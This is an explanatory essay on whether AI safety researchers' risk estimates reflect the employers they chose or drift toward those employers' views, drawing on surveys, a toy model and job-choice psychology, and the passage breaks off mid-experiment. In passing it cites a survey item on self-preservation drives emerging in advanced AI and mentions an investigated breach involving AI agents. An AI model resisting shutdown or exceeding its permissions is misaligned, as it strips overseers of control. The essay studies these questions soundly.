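# How to tell whether AI safety researchers choose employers by their risk estimates or revise the estimates to fit their employers

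## The two explanations and what each claims

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of them estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. People in the field usually call this *risk estimate* p(doom). Estimates vary enormously, including by employer. A safety researcher at a company that builds AI may well give a much lower figure than one at a nonprofit that warns against building it.

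Researchers' risk estimates could come to match their employers in two ways. Researchers may form an estimate first and then choose the employer where, given that estimate, their work would do the most good. Or they may take the job first, for whatever reason, and come to hold (or at least state) an estimate that suits it. The difference matters to anyone who treats the estimates as evidence about AI. If an employee of an AI company puts the risk at 10%, that figure is a judgment about AI if the employee would have given it before joining, but mostly a reflection of the job if it came from a wish to feel good about working there. The same applies to an estimate of 90% from someone whose salary comes from donors who fear AI.

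### The gap in the 2021 survey

Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) provides an early measurement of the gap. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Respondents estimated how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was about 0.4 and the median 0.3. They gave lower estimates for the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research, with a mean of about 0.3 and a median of 0.2.

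Twenty-seven people named their employer. In the discussion under the results Bensinger worked out the mean answer to the question about unintended AI behaviour for two of the groups: 0.8 at MIRI and about 0.21 at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He also published the individual answers without names, and they give a fuller picture:

| Employer | Replies | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
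|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Open Philanthropy, a funder | 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Not stated | 16 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

(One more respondent gave ranges instead of numbers.) The highest risk estimate at OpenAI was less than half the lowest at MIRI. If all eleven answers had come from one common pool, the chance that the five highest would all be from MIRI would be 1 in 462. That figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because MIRI and OpenAI are the most extreme pair in the table.

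It also doesn't correct for who chose to reply, and the groups are tiny. Only five of the 17 people Bensinger asked at MIRI named it as their employer in a reply, and nobody identified themselves as working at DeepMind. Bensinger himself cautioned that people's views may have affected whether they answered, and that some knew he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. One respondent wrote that a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another pointed out that the question covered both a ruined world and a wonderful one that falls short of what it might have been, and would have given a lower number for ruin alone. The answers are therefore not quite risk estimates in the sense defined above. A second survey from the same year, with a different question and only one respondent who named MIRI, produced a median of 0.1.

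The survey is also old. It predates ChatGPT, and Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies, does not appear in it. Later surveys asked different people different questions. Still, in 2021 colleagues in one small field, answering the same question in the same month, disagreed roughly by employer, and that pattern needs explaining.

### Sorting

A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Labs hire safety researchers to test those models, study what goes on inside them and train them to behave as intended. An *outside organisation* is any other employer of AI safety researchers, such as a nonprofit, an evaluator that tests models, a funder, a university or a government institute.

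People who choose between these employers to reduce the risk usually have a *theory of change*, an account of how their work will reduce it. The theory of change is what connects a risk estimate to a job. Jay Bailey, who was weighing a safety job at Google DeepMind against one at Australia's new AI safety institute, put the connection simply: the harder you think alignment is, the less value you should place on working at a frontier company. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it.)

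If researchers choose employers by their risk estimates, a gap in estimates can appear between employers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one researcher thinks that alignment is difficult but that current methods are on the right track. That person will have a fairly low risk estimate and will want to work inside a lab, where they can apply those methods to the strongest models. Another researcher thinks the current methods will fail on any system smarter than its makers. That person will see safety work at a lab as a way of making a dangerous product easier to sell, and will think that telling the public about the danger is a better use of a career.

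*Sorting* means choosing an employer because of a risk estimate one already holds. There is good reason to think this has happened a lot. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 mainly because they felt OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. These people therefore had views about AI risk before they joined Anthropic.

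They were worried, but they started a frontier lab. A high risk estimate leads people to avoid labs only if they also think a lab is a bad place to reduce the risk. Plenty of worried people think the opposite, that if someone is going to build this technology, it is better for careful people to do it. Others find that reasoning appalling. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Under the sorting explanation, researchers form their risk estimate and theory of change first and choose an employer based on both, so labs need not fill up with optimists.

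### Drift, learning and rationalization

The rival explanation is *drift*, in which a person's estimate moves towards the view that is common at their employer, or convenient for it. The term covers both good and bad reasons for the change. Someone who joins a lab sees unreleased models, hears about failed experiments and talks to people who have thought about the problem for a decade, and we should expect this to change some estimates. *Learning* is drift caused by good evidence or arguments met on the job. *Rationalization* is drift caused by the wish to justify a job the person already holds or wants, and the person finds the reasons afterwards.

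One forum commenter, who was considering a job at Anthropic, separated the possibilities in much the same way. The commenter imagined joining and, a year later, holding views that people found surprisingly Anthropic-like. Three things would explain the resemblance: which people want to work there in the first place, what colleagues had argued, and pressure, such as a selfish wish to keep the income or, one could add, to keep one's standing. The commenter expected the first two to account for most of the resemblance, regarded persuasion by colleagues as broadly good, and claimed enough of a record of independence to resist the pressure.

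The reply was that people often believe they are special and can resist groupthink, and they are often wrong. Even someone who does resist is not safe, because their colleagues may not have. If income and status shape which opinions people at a company hold, they also shape which opinions those people pass on over lunch, so a newcomer who resists the direct pressure is still exposed to it through colleagues' arguments.

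This seems right, and it makes learning harder to distinguish from rationalization than the definitions suggest. A researcher might hear five decent arguments that alignment is tractable and none of the five decent arguments against, because the people who found those convincing have left or never came. That researcher would end up too optimistic despite weighing everything they heard honestly. The alignment researcher Leo Gao has described distortions of thinking inside labs, and any account of them has to allow for bias that comes from the group more than from any one member.

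### What rationalization is, and what it isn't

In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) say that a person who rationalizes first favours a conclusion because of some factor, such as self-interest, that is poor evidence for it. The person then looks for reasons to support the conclusion, and the same factor biases the search. The resulting reasons do not mention that factor. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also require at least a minimum of sincerity, so a researcher who privately believes the risk is 60% but says 10% to keep the peace is lying rather than rationalizing.

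They offer two tests for a researcher who has joined a lab and now puts the risk at 10%, citing progress in understanding the inner workings of models. The first is whether the researcher would still say 10%, and cite something else, if the research results didn't exist. The second is whether the results would still have seemed good enough to justify 10% if the researcher had no wish to keep the job. A yes to the first and a no to the second point towards rationalization.

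Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat these tests as symptoms of rationalization, not as a definition, partly because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes lands on reasons strong enough to convince a fair-minded person. The researcher's argument about the inner workings of models may be sound, and 10% may be the right number. Calling the argument a rationalization means claiming that it isn't what moved the researcher, which doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Similarly, a MIRI employee could believe in a high risk for bad reasons and be right.

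The psychologist Fiery Cushman views rationalization more favorably. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), he describes it as a process in which a person acts, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them. He thinks this is often useful because instincts, habits and social norms carry information that conscious reasoning lacks. An infant who instinctively pulls back from a drop may correctly conclude from this that heights are dangerous. Similarly, a researcher who joined a lab mostly because admired friends had joined could be picking up something those friends knew, and working out the reasons later.

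Cushman's critics, whose replies the journal printed with the article, doubt that the favorable cases are typical. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe a customer who receives a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill, thinks up several grounds for keeping it, and only then walks off. The customer rationalizes before acting, and might not have kept the money otherwise. Similarly, a researcher who revises a risk estimate before signing a contract can still be rationalizing, if they already wanted the job. Ellis and Schwitzgebel also complain that rationalizers are hard to argue with. When someone refutes their stated reason, they offer another, because they never disclosed the real basis of their belief.

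Other critics accept that rationalization is useful but deny that its usefulness depends much on whether the resulting beliefs are true. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that it sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. In another reply to Cushman, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones propose that it helps people commit to a course of action and pursue it without hesitating, whether or not the belief is correct. A safety researcher who has stopped regularly reconsidering whether to quit probably does get more research done.

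Some sceptics, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubt that rationalization is common. A further reply to Cushman concludes that reasoning is pervasive and rationalization rare. It argues that the reasons people cite do affect their judgments, because the judgments change when experimenters change the facts behind those reasons. Asked about pushing someone to save five others, for example, only 27% of participants called it wrong once they learned that the victim had tried to kill the five. But the same sceptics expect rationalization to be particularly common where a situation is ambiguous and people struggle to choose between comparable options, which fits a researcher who has two job offers and a risk estimate that swings with mood.

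### The pressures at each kind of employer

The obvious pressure at frontier labs is money. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held stock worth about $232 billion at the offer price, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Early hires hold far more than recent ones, and the company's market value has since slipped from $1.5 trillion at the offer towards $1 trillion. Employees could sell only a small part of their holdings on the first day. For now, an employee who concludes that the company ought to stop is favoring an outcome that would shrink most of their own wealth.

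People may not notice that money is influencing them. Bailey promised friends that, if he joined a frontier lab, he would give away everything he earned above what a less lucrative job would have paid. His gut interest in the lab job he was applying for dropped almost at once, though he lives well below his means and had no offer. Before the promise, he had not noticed the money affecting his thinking. One reader suggested instead that the thought of making huge donations is unpleasant in a way that forgoing a salary is not. This single anecdote concerns the appeal of a job, not a risk estimate, but it is a reason to give less weight to people's claims that they don't care about the money, even when they are sincere. Anthropic seems to have similar worries about its applicants. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company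 asks them what they would do if the stock fell to zero.

Money may not be the main influence. When accused of bias on this subject, the founder of one AI company answered that peers sway opinion far more than income does, and pointed to the billionaires who campaign for higher taxes. Lab researchers spend their days among people who have all decided that working at a lab is acceptable. Many also trained in machine learning and would lose work they love if AI development halted.

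For a lab safety researcher, the convenient risk estimate is high enough to make the job important and low enough to make the company defensible. It isn't zero, because a researcher who thought there was no risk would have no reason to do safety work.

Researchers at outside organisations face pressures too. A forum critic observed that MIRI pays its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and its president Nate Soares $235,000, and argued that donations would stop if they announced that the risk was small. Defenders reasonably replied that Soares, a former Google software engineer, could earn more by going back. They added that a donor once gave Yudkowsky cryptocurrency partly, as he understood it, so that he would feel freer to change his mind, and that he has already publicly reversed MIRI's mission twice. The financial pressure at MIRI therefore looks much weaker than at a company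 where the average employee holds tens of millions in stock. But reputation also matters, because someone who has warned of catastrophe for twenty years would find it painful to retract the warning at any salary. Researchers may also face pressure from their community. One member of the effective altruism movement, from which many safety researchers come, complained that status and jobs there go to people who share its leaders' priorities, while dissenters must keep defending themselves.

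Outside organisations depend on a few donors, whose money increasingly comes from AI. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that investigated a breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies going public. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes nonprofits preparing to ask the company's employees for gifts. An organisation that hopes for those gifts has a reason to call the risk serious, but also a reason not to call Anthropic reckless.

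### Sorting first and drifting later

The two explanations can both be true of the same person. Bailey feared that he would join a lab to reduce the risk, absorb the local way of thinking, wrongly decide that alignment wasn't so hard after all, and end up doing work that did not help. Joe Carlsmith, who led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy for years before moving to Anthropic in November 2025, explained the decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). His published views came well before the job, so they are good evidence of why he went, but they can't show how the job will affect his views.

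Sorting can also contribute to drift. If people choose employers by their risk estimates, each employer ends up full of people who agree, and newcomers hear almost no arguments against the prevailing estimate. Someone might join because their estimate of 15% makes the job look worthwhile, then lower it to 8% over two years. Sorting explains why they joined, and drift explains the seven-point fall. A survey taken after the fall would record only the 8%.

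## Why comparing employers at one moment cannot decide the question

By the time researchers answer a survey, they have already chosen an employer, and the employer has had some time to influence their risk estimates. A small model shows that sorting (researchers choosing employers by their risk estimates) and drift (researchers revising their estimates to fit their employers) can produce exactly the same survey results.

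### A model of the choice

Let *p* be a researcher's risk estimate, and suppose the researcher values safety work inside a lab at *k*·*p*(1 − *p*), where *k* stands for how much good a lab job can do. This value is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and peaks when *p* is 0.5. The formula assumes that one more safety researcher does the most good when disaster is about as likely as not. If disaster is nearly impossible, there is little to prevent, and if it is nearly certain, one more person testing models probably won't prevent it.

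Suppose the same researcher values outside work to slow AI down at *c*·*p*, where *c* is how much good that work can do. The researcher then values this work more as the danger grows.

The researcher joins the lab when *k*·*p*(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*·*p*, which simplifies to *p* being below 1 − *c*/*k*. That value is the *switch point*, the risk estimate above which a researcher following their own theory of change would choose outside work instead. If *k* is 100 and *c* is 50, the switch point is 0.5. Someone whose estimate is 0.2 values lab work at 16 and outside work at 10, so they join the lab. Someone whose estimate is 0.8 also values lab work at 16 but values outside work at 40, so they work outside it.

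These functions are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *k* or *c*, and a different theory of change can reverse the result. A researcher might think that university research will be enough if the risk is mild, but that only people working next to the strongest models can help if it is severe. That researcher might value lab work at *k*·*p*², and would then join the lab only when *p* is *above* *c*/*k*. Anthropic's founders, who left one lab out of worry and started another, seem closer to this researcher than to the first. So if researchers choose employers by their risk estimates, lab staff could be more or less worried than outsiders, depending on the theory of change.

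### Two histories with the same result

Suppose a large group of researchers has risk estimates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and all of them hold the first theory of change and have a switch point of 0.5.

Under pure sorting, everyone with a risk estimate below 0.5 joins a lab, everyone with a higher estimate joins an outside organisation, and nobody revises their estimate afterwards. Estimates are then spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 in the labs and from 0.5 to 1 outside them.

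Under pure drift, a coin toss decides who works where, so both groups start with estimates spread evenly from 0 to 1. After they start work, each lab researcher's estimate halves, so 0.2 becomes 0.1, and each outside researcher's estimate moves halfway to 1, so 0.2 becomes 0.6. Lab estimates are then spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and outside estimates from 0.5 to 1.

The two histories match in their averages, their extremes and everything in between. A larger sample wouldn't help, because a million honest answers would fit both histories equally well. What separates them is what people believed before they took the job:

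| History | Lab average before joining | Outside average before joining | Lab average at the survey | Outside average at the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sorting | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pure drift | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Some of each | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The third row is probably the most realistic. Researchers who will end up at different employers already differ by 0.2 before they start, and the gap then grows to 0.5. Sorting accounts for 0.2 of the final gap and drift for the other 0.3. The same subtraction is possible for real employers, but it requires estimates that the people in the later survey made before they wanted their jobs.

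Sorting and drift can each account for any pattern a survey finds, not only one with neat numbers. With sorting, everyone could have held their current estimate before they applied. With drift, the groups could have started out alike, and each employer could then have moved its people's estimates by the required amount. Some of these histories would be hard to believe, such as one in which a lab takes most of its staff from 0.9 to 0.1 within a few months, but the reasons for disbelieving them would have to come from outside the survey.

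Overlap between the risk estimates of researchers at labs and those elsewhere doesn't settle the question either. Real researchers disagree about how much good each kind of job does, so they have different switch points. If risk estimates and switch points are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are unrelated to each other, pure sorting produces average risk estimates of one third at labs and two thirds outside. Many researchers with high estimates then work at labs, and many with low estimates work elsewhere, even though all of them chose their employers by their risk estimates.

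### What each explanation predicts

Comparing researchers' estimates from before and after they take a job can separate sorting from drift, but not learning from rationalization, since both of those change a person's estimate. Telling those two apart requires other evidence, such as what happens to *movers*, researchers who have given an estimate both before and after changing employers. The table lists what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only one that applied.

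| Sign | Sorting | Learning | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap between employers on one date | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Estimates before applying | Already differ by future employer | Similar across future employers | Similar, unless wanting the job has already changed them |
| Timing | The estimate changes first and the job follows | The estimate changes after the person meets new evidence | The estimate changes around the time the person commits to the job, with or without new evidence |
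| Revisions on the job | Follow public news, much as they do at other employers | Go up or down with the evidence | Go mostly in the direction that suits the employer |
| Movers | Show little change that the new job could explain | Keep what they learned at the old job and add to it | Come to suit the new employer, and drop old arguments without an answer to them |
| Departures | Follow a change that carries the estimate past the switch point | Follow evidence from inside that carries it past the switch point | Rarely come from a change in the estimate, which may change once the job is over |
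| Choices of work and money | Fit the estimate from the start | Change when the estimate changes | May still fit the old estimate |

The same predictions apply to outside organisations, though the convenient estimate there is often high. If a researcher joins a nonprofit that campaigns against AI development and raises their estimate from 30% to 70% without hearing a new argument, the change looks as much like rationalization as a drop to 10% at a lab would.

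The prediction in the last cell is the weakest. Rationalization involves at least some sincerity, so a person who has talked themselves into 10% may well save for retirement like someone who believes 10%. In the row on revisions, a one-way pattern is weaker evidence of rationalization than it appears, because honest learners who hear only one side will also mostly move in one direction.

### How much a sign should count

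Most signs are possible under every explanation. How strongly a sign favors one explanation over its rival depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the sign is under the first explanation than under the second.

Suppose a researcher lowers their estimate from 30% to 15% in their first year at a lab. To use invented numbers, say 60 out of 100 new employees would do this if drift were the right explanation, and 20 out of 100 would do it if sorting were, perhaps because the public news about AI safety was good that year. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3 in favour of drift. Someone who had considered the two explanations equally likely should now give drift a probability of 75%. If they had considered sorting four times as likely, their odds of drift to sorting should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which still favours sorting.

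In the model above, the gap between employers is certain under both histories. Its likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, so seeing the gap gives no reason to favour either history.

Multiplying the ratios of several signs can overstate the evidence for drift, because the signs may not be independent. Suppose the researcher also tells an interviewer that the risk is 15%, and stops donating to a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. If each of these signs also had a ratio of 3 when taken alone, multiplying all three ratios would give 27 and raise the probability of drift from 50% to about 96%.

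Multiplying the ratios would be a mistake, because that works only when the signs are independent under each explanation, and the second and third signs mostly follow from the first. A person who now believes 15%, for whatever reason, will say 15% when asked and may well lose interest in a pause. Once we know about the revision, the interview and the donations are about as likely under sorting as under drift, so their ratios are close to 1 and the combined ratio stays close to 3.

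Signs from different people may not be independent either. If ten colleagues watch the same demonstration of an unreleased model and all lower their estimates that week, the ten revisions have one cause and shouldn't count as ten pieces of evidence. This is a particular problem in a field as small as AI safety, where colleagues eat together, read the same documents and often knew each other before they were hired.

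### Are outsiders as worried as lab staff?

People also argue from the absence of a gap between experts with and without ties to the big AI companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), responds to commentators who suspect that AI companies warn about extinction for selfish reasons. The suspected motives include making the product sound powerful, distracting from harms it already causes, and persuading governments to ban everyone except a few big companies. One of Alexander's replies is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those with ties.

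Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences. He says most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. He adds that 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the survey, her fourth after editions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

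Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio both began campaigning about the dangers of AI in 2023, while LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Hinton is an awkward example of an unaffiliated expert, since he worked at Google until he left to speak out.

Alexander's evidence is a good reply to the cynics who suspect lab staff of exaggerating the risk. If so many people with no stake in a lab put the risk at 10% or more, nobody needs such a stake to arrive at that figure. But the more obvious worry about a safety researcher at a lab is that the job leads them to understate the risk, and the evidence is much less relevant to that.

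A comparison needs a figure for each group, and Alexander has a survey figure only for the outsiders. For lab staff there are individual statements. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes a video in which Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic gave a figure above 10% for the next ten years. Both estimates would place them in the worried half of the conference authors. But Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected Nanda's testimonial and others from people who wanted to warn the public, so lab employees who put the risk at 1% had little reason to take part.

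The largest collection of opinion from lab employees has a similar problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It cited "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement gives no probabilities, and it doesn't show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, so signing would hardly have set an OpenAI employee against the company's leadership.

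The figure for outsiders is also less reliable than it looks. In the 2023 edition of the same survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. A difference in wording could therefore hide a moderate gap between labs and universities, or make one appear where none exists. A rise from one edition to the next also does not show that anyone became more worried, since different people may have published at the conferences or chosen to reply.

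In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction. They argue that the question treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In summer 2024, they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked each what one thing about AI worried them most. About 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often.

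The two results can both be right, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about fake news, which they see every day. But "just as concerned" could refer to the probability someone gives or to how much they worry, and a person who gives 10% when asked is not necessarily concerned in the same way as someone who has built a career around the risk.

### What equal averages would show

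A proper survey that found the same average risk estimate among conference authors and safety researchers at labs would count against drift only if the two groups had also started out the same, and there is no reason to expect that. Conference authors chose to work on AI, but safety researchers at labs chose to work on its dangers, usually because they were worried about them.

Imagine that university researchers hold an average risk estimate of 0.15 throughout, while lab safety researchers arrive with an average of 0.35 and drift down to 0.15. Sorting into safety work would have created a gap of 0.2, and lab jobs would then have closed it by cutting the lab researchers' average by more than half. A survey taken afterward would show the same average in both groups, and a reader who saw only those averages would conclude that employers made no difference.

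Averages can also agree because "outsiders" include both professors who find the subject silly and people at MIRI who expect extinction. If the risk estimates of twenty professors average 0.1 and those of five campaigners average 0.8, the average for all twenty-five is 0.24. A lab where everyone says 0.24 would have the same average as the outsiders but agree with neither group.

### How safety researchers differ from other researchers

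Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides some evidence that safety researchers do start from a different place. Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and Field reported the averages by professional role. Four of the statements bear most directly on risk:

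| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On whether the risks are overstated, academics and industry staff differ by only 0.3 points, while safety researchers are 1.7 points below the academics. The kind of work people do is associated with a much larger difference on this question than whether they work at a university or a company. Ordinary academics are therefore a poor baseline for safety researchers at labs.

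The groups are tiny, however. The averages fit a group of seven safety researchers and a group of 14 industry staff. With so few people and such varied answers, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3 points. A gap of 1.7 is much harder to attribute to chance, but most of the safety researchers came through a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. They may not be typical of people who have spent years at an employer. But a summer fellowship leaves little time for views to change, so a good part of their concern probably comes from already worried people choosing the field.

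Field's categories also don't separate safety researchers at labs from those elsewhere. A safety researcher at OpenAI and one at MIRI would both count as safety researchers, and "industry" includes engineers at any company that uses machine learning. The survey can therefore show that people who work on safety are more worried than people who don't, but not whether safety researchers at labs are less worried than those elsewhere.

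Field found that participants who knew less about AI safety were less concerned, and suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the literature. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn the AI off, against 41% of the others. As with differences between employers, this could be drift or sorting. Reading the literature may have made people worried (drift), or people who were already worried may have chosen to read it (sorting).

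Field did measure one change directly, by asking participants for their opinions before and after they read one of four short passages. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. This is mild evidence that people don't change their minds about AI risk easily, which would limit drift towards their employers' views. But reading a stranger's essay for a few minutes is very different from spending two years among colleagues.

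### Newer surveys that record where people work

O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents by type of employer and found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. One would expect a difference in this direction whether company jobs made people more relaxed or relaxed people took company jobs. The difference didn't extend to every question about risk, since similar shares in every sector agreed that most people don't understand the potential risks.

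The other surveys are too small, but this one has thousands of responses. It still does not measure how individuals' views change over time, and its company researchers come from firms of all kinds, with few working on safety. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026), an article on another survey, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. There could be such a majority whether researchers at different employers broadly agree or are deeply split.

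The closest thing to a recent comparison by employer is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025: seven at frontier labs, four who used to work at one, nine in academia, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about whether AI will soon automate AI research, and what would follow. The interviewers didn't collect risk estimates in the sense used here, but views differed clearly by employer. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly direct path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. The former lab researchers had mixed views.

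On this question, lab staff took the prospect of rapid AI improvement more seriously than professors did. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, by contrast, OpenAI staff were far less worried than MIRI staff. The two findings are compatible, because believing that AI will improve quickly is different from believing that it will end in disaster, and professors are very different from MIRI employees. Anyone who asks whether lab jobs make people more or less alarmed therefore needs to specify which belief they mean and whom they are comparing lab staff with.

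Together, the interviewees' explanations for the division covered all the possibilities. Some interviewees at labs said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for labs, which is sorting. One former lab researcher credited watching progress from inside and seeing old objections fail, which is learning. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. That incentive could lead staff to rationalize, or it could just produce sales talk.

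One academic said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and another said that people who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion (AI systems building ever better AI systems) risk looking like crackpots. These accounts suggest that a university job can also influence the views a person states, even without a financial incentive such as stock options.

These explanations are guesses about colleagues and rivals, and people tend to explain their own side's views by evidence and the other side's by incentives. The sample was also far from random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks and recommendations. Field and colleagues recorded what these researchers believed in the late summer of 2025, when the seven lab employees already had their jobs. To tell how much of the disagreement comes from researchers choosing employers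 who share their views, and how much from their views changing to fit their employers, we would need to know what the same seven thought before they applied.

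## Whether choosing a job changes how people judge it

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether people come to like something more because they chose it. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, an unpleasant tension people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. Someone who turns down a good job can relieve the tension by deciding that the job wasn't so good. If most people do this after most choices, we should expect some rationalization from safety researchers who join a lab or a campaigning nonprofit, even before we examine their beliefs. If the effect is rare or tiny, the better first guess is sorting, in which researchers choose employers that fit the risk estimates they already hold.

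### Students who rated real employers

The most relevant studies followed students into their first jobs. Victor Vroom (1966) asked graduate students in industrial management to name the three organisations they would most like to work for. The students rated how much they cared about each of 15 goals, and how much each organisation would help them reach it. For each organisation, Vroom calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A high correlation meant the student expected the organisation to provide what they cared about most. 76% of students joined the organisation with the highest correlation among those that made them an offer.

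Vroom took the ratings again just after the students had chosen, and Vroom and Deci (1971) followed them up after one year and after three and a half. Lawler and colleagues (1975), in *Job choice and post decision dissonance*, asked people who were applying to accounting firms how desirable the firms were. They asked before the applications, after the applicants had accepted an offer, and after a year of work. Shumway (1978), in *A Longitudinal Expectancy Analysis of Occupational Choice*, reports the ratings of the chosen employer from both projects:

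| Study | Scale | Before | Just after choosing | After 1 year | After 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vroom; Vroom and Deci | Correlation, higher is better | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Lawler and colleagues | 1 is most desirable, 9 is least | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | – |

Both groups thought better of their employer just after choosing it, then less well of it a year later. The accountants' decline was small and may have been due to chance, and they still liked their firms more than they had before choosing. Vroom's graduates liked theirs less than they had before choosing. Vroom and Deci concluded that dissonance had inflated the graduates' expectations and that the real job then disappointed them. Among about a dozen graduates who had since changed jobs, they also found that those newest to their jobs were the most satisfied.

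The ratings could also have changed for reasons other than dissonance. Between the first and second ratings, applicants went to interviews, met their future colleagues and found out what they would earn. Someone who visits four firms and joins the most impressive one has good reason to rate it higher than before. Every applicant's impressions also contain some error, and people tend to join a firm they have overestimated, so the later fall could happen because a year of work corrects the error. To separate these explanations, one would need a group who went through the same interviews but hadn't yet chosen.

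Even if dissonance did cause the rise, a convenient risk estimate might last longer than a flattering view of an employer. Employees find out every day whether the hours and colleagues are as good as they hoped. But if their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI fell too far in the month they signed, daily experience may not correct it.

### Ratings that move before the decision

Early dissonance theorists held that people adjust their views only after they commit to a choice. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this with imaginary job offers. In their first experiment, 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, rated possible features of a marketing job, such as a short commute or a private office. They then received offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and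 an 18-minute commute, but below-average pay and little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $1,400 more and gave more holiday, but the job came with a cubicle and a 40-minute commute.

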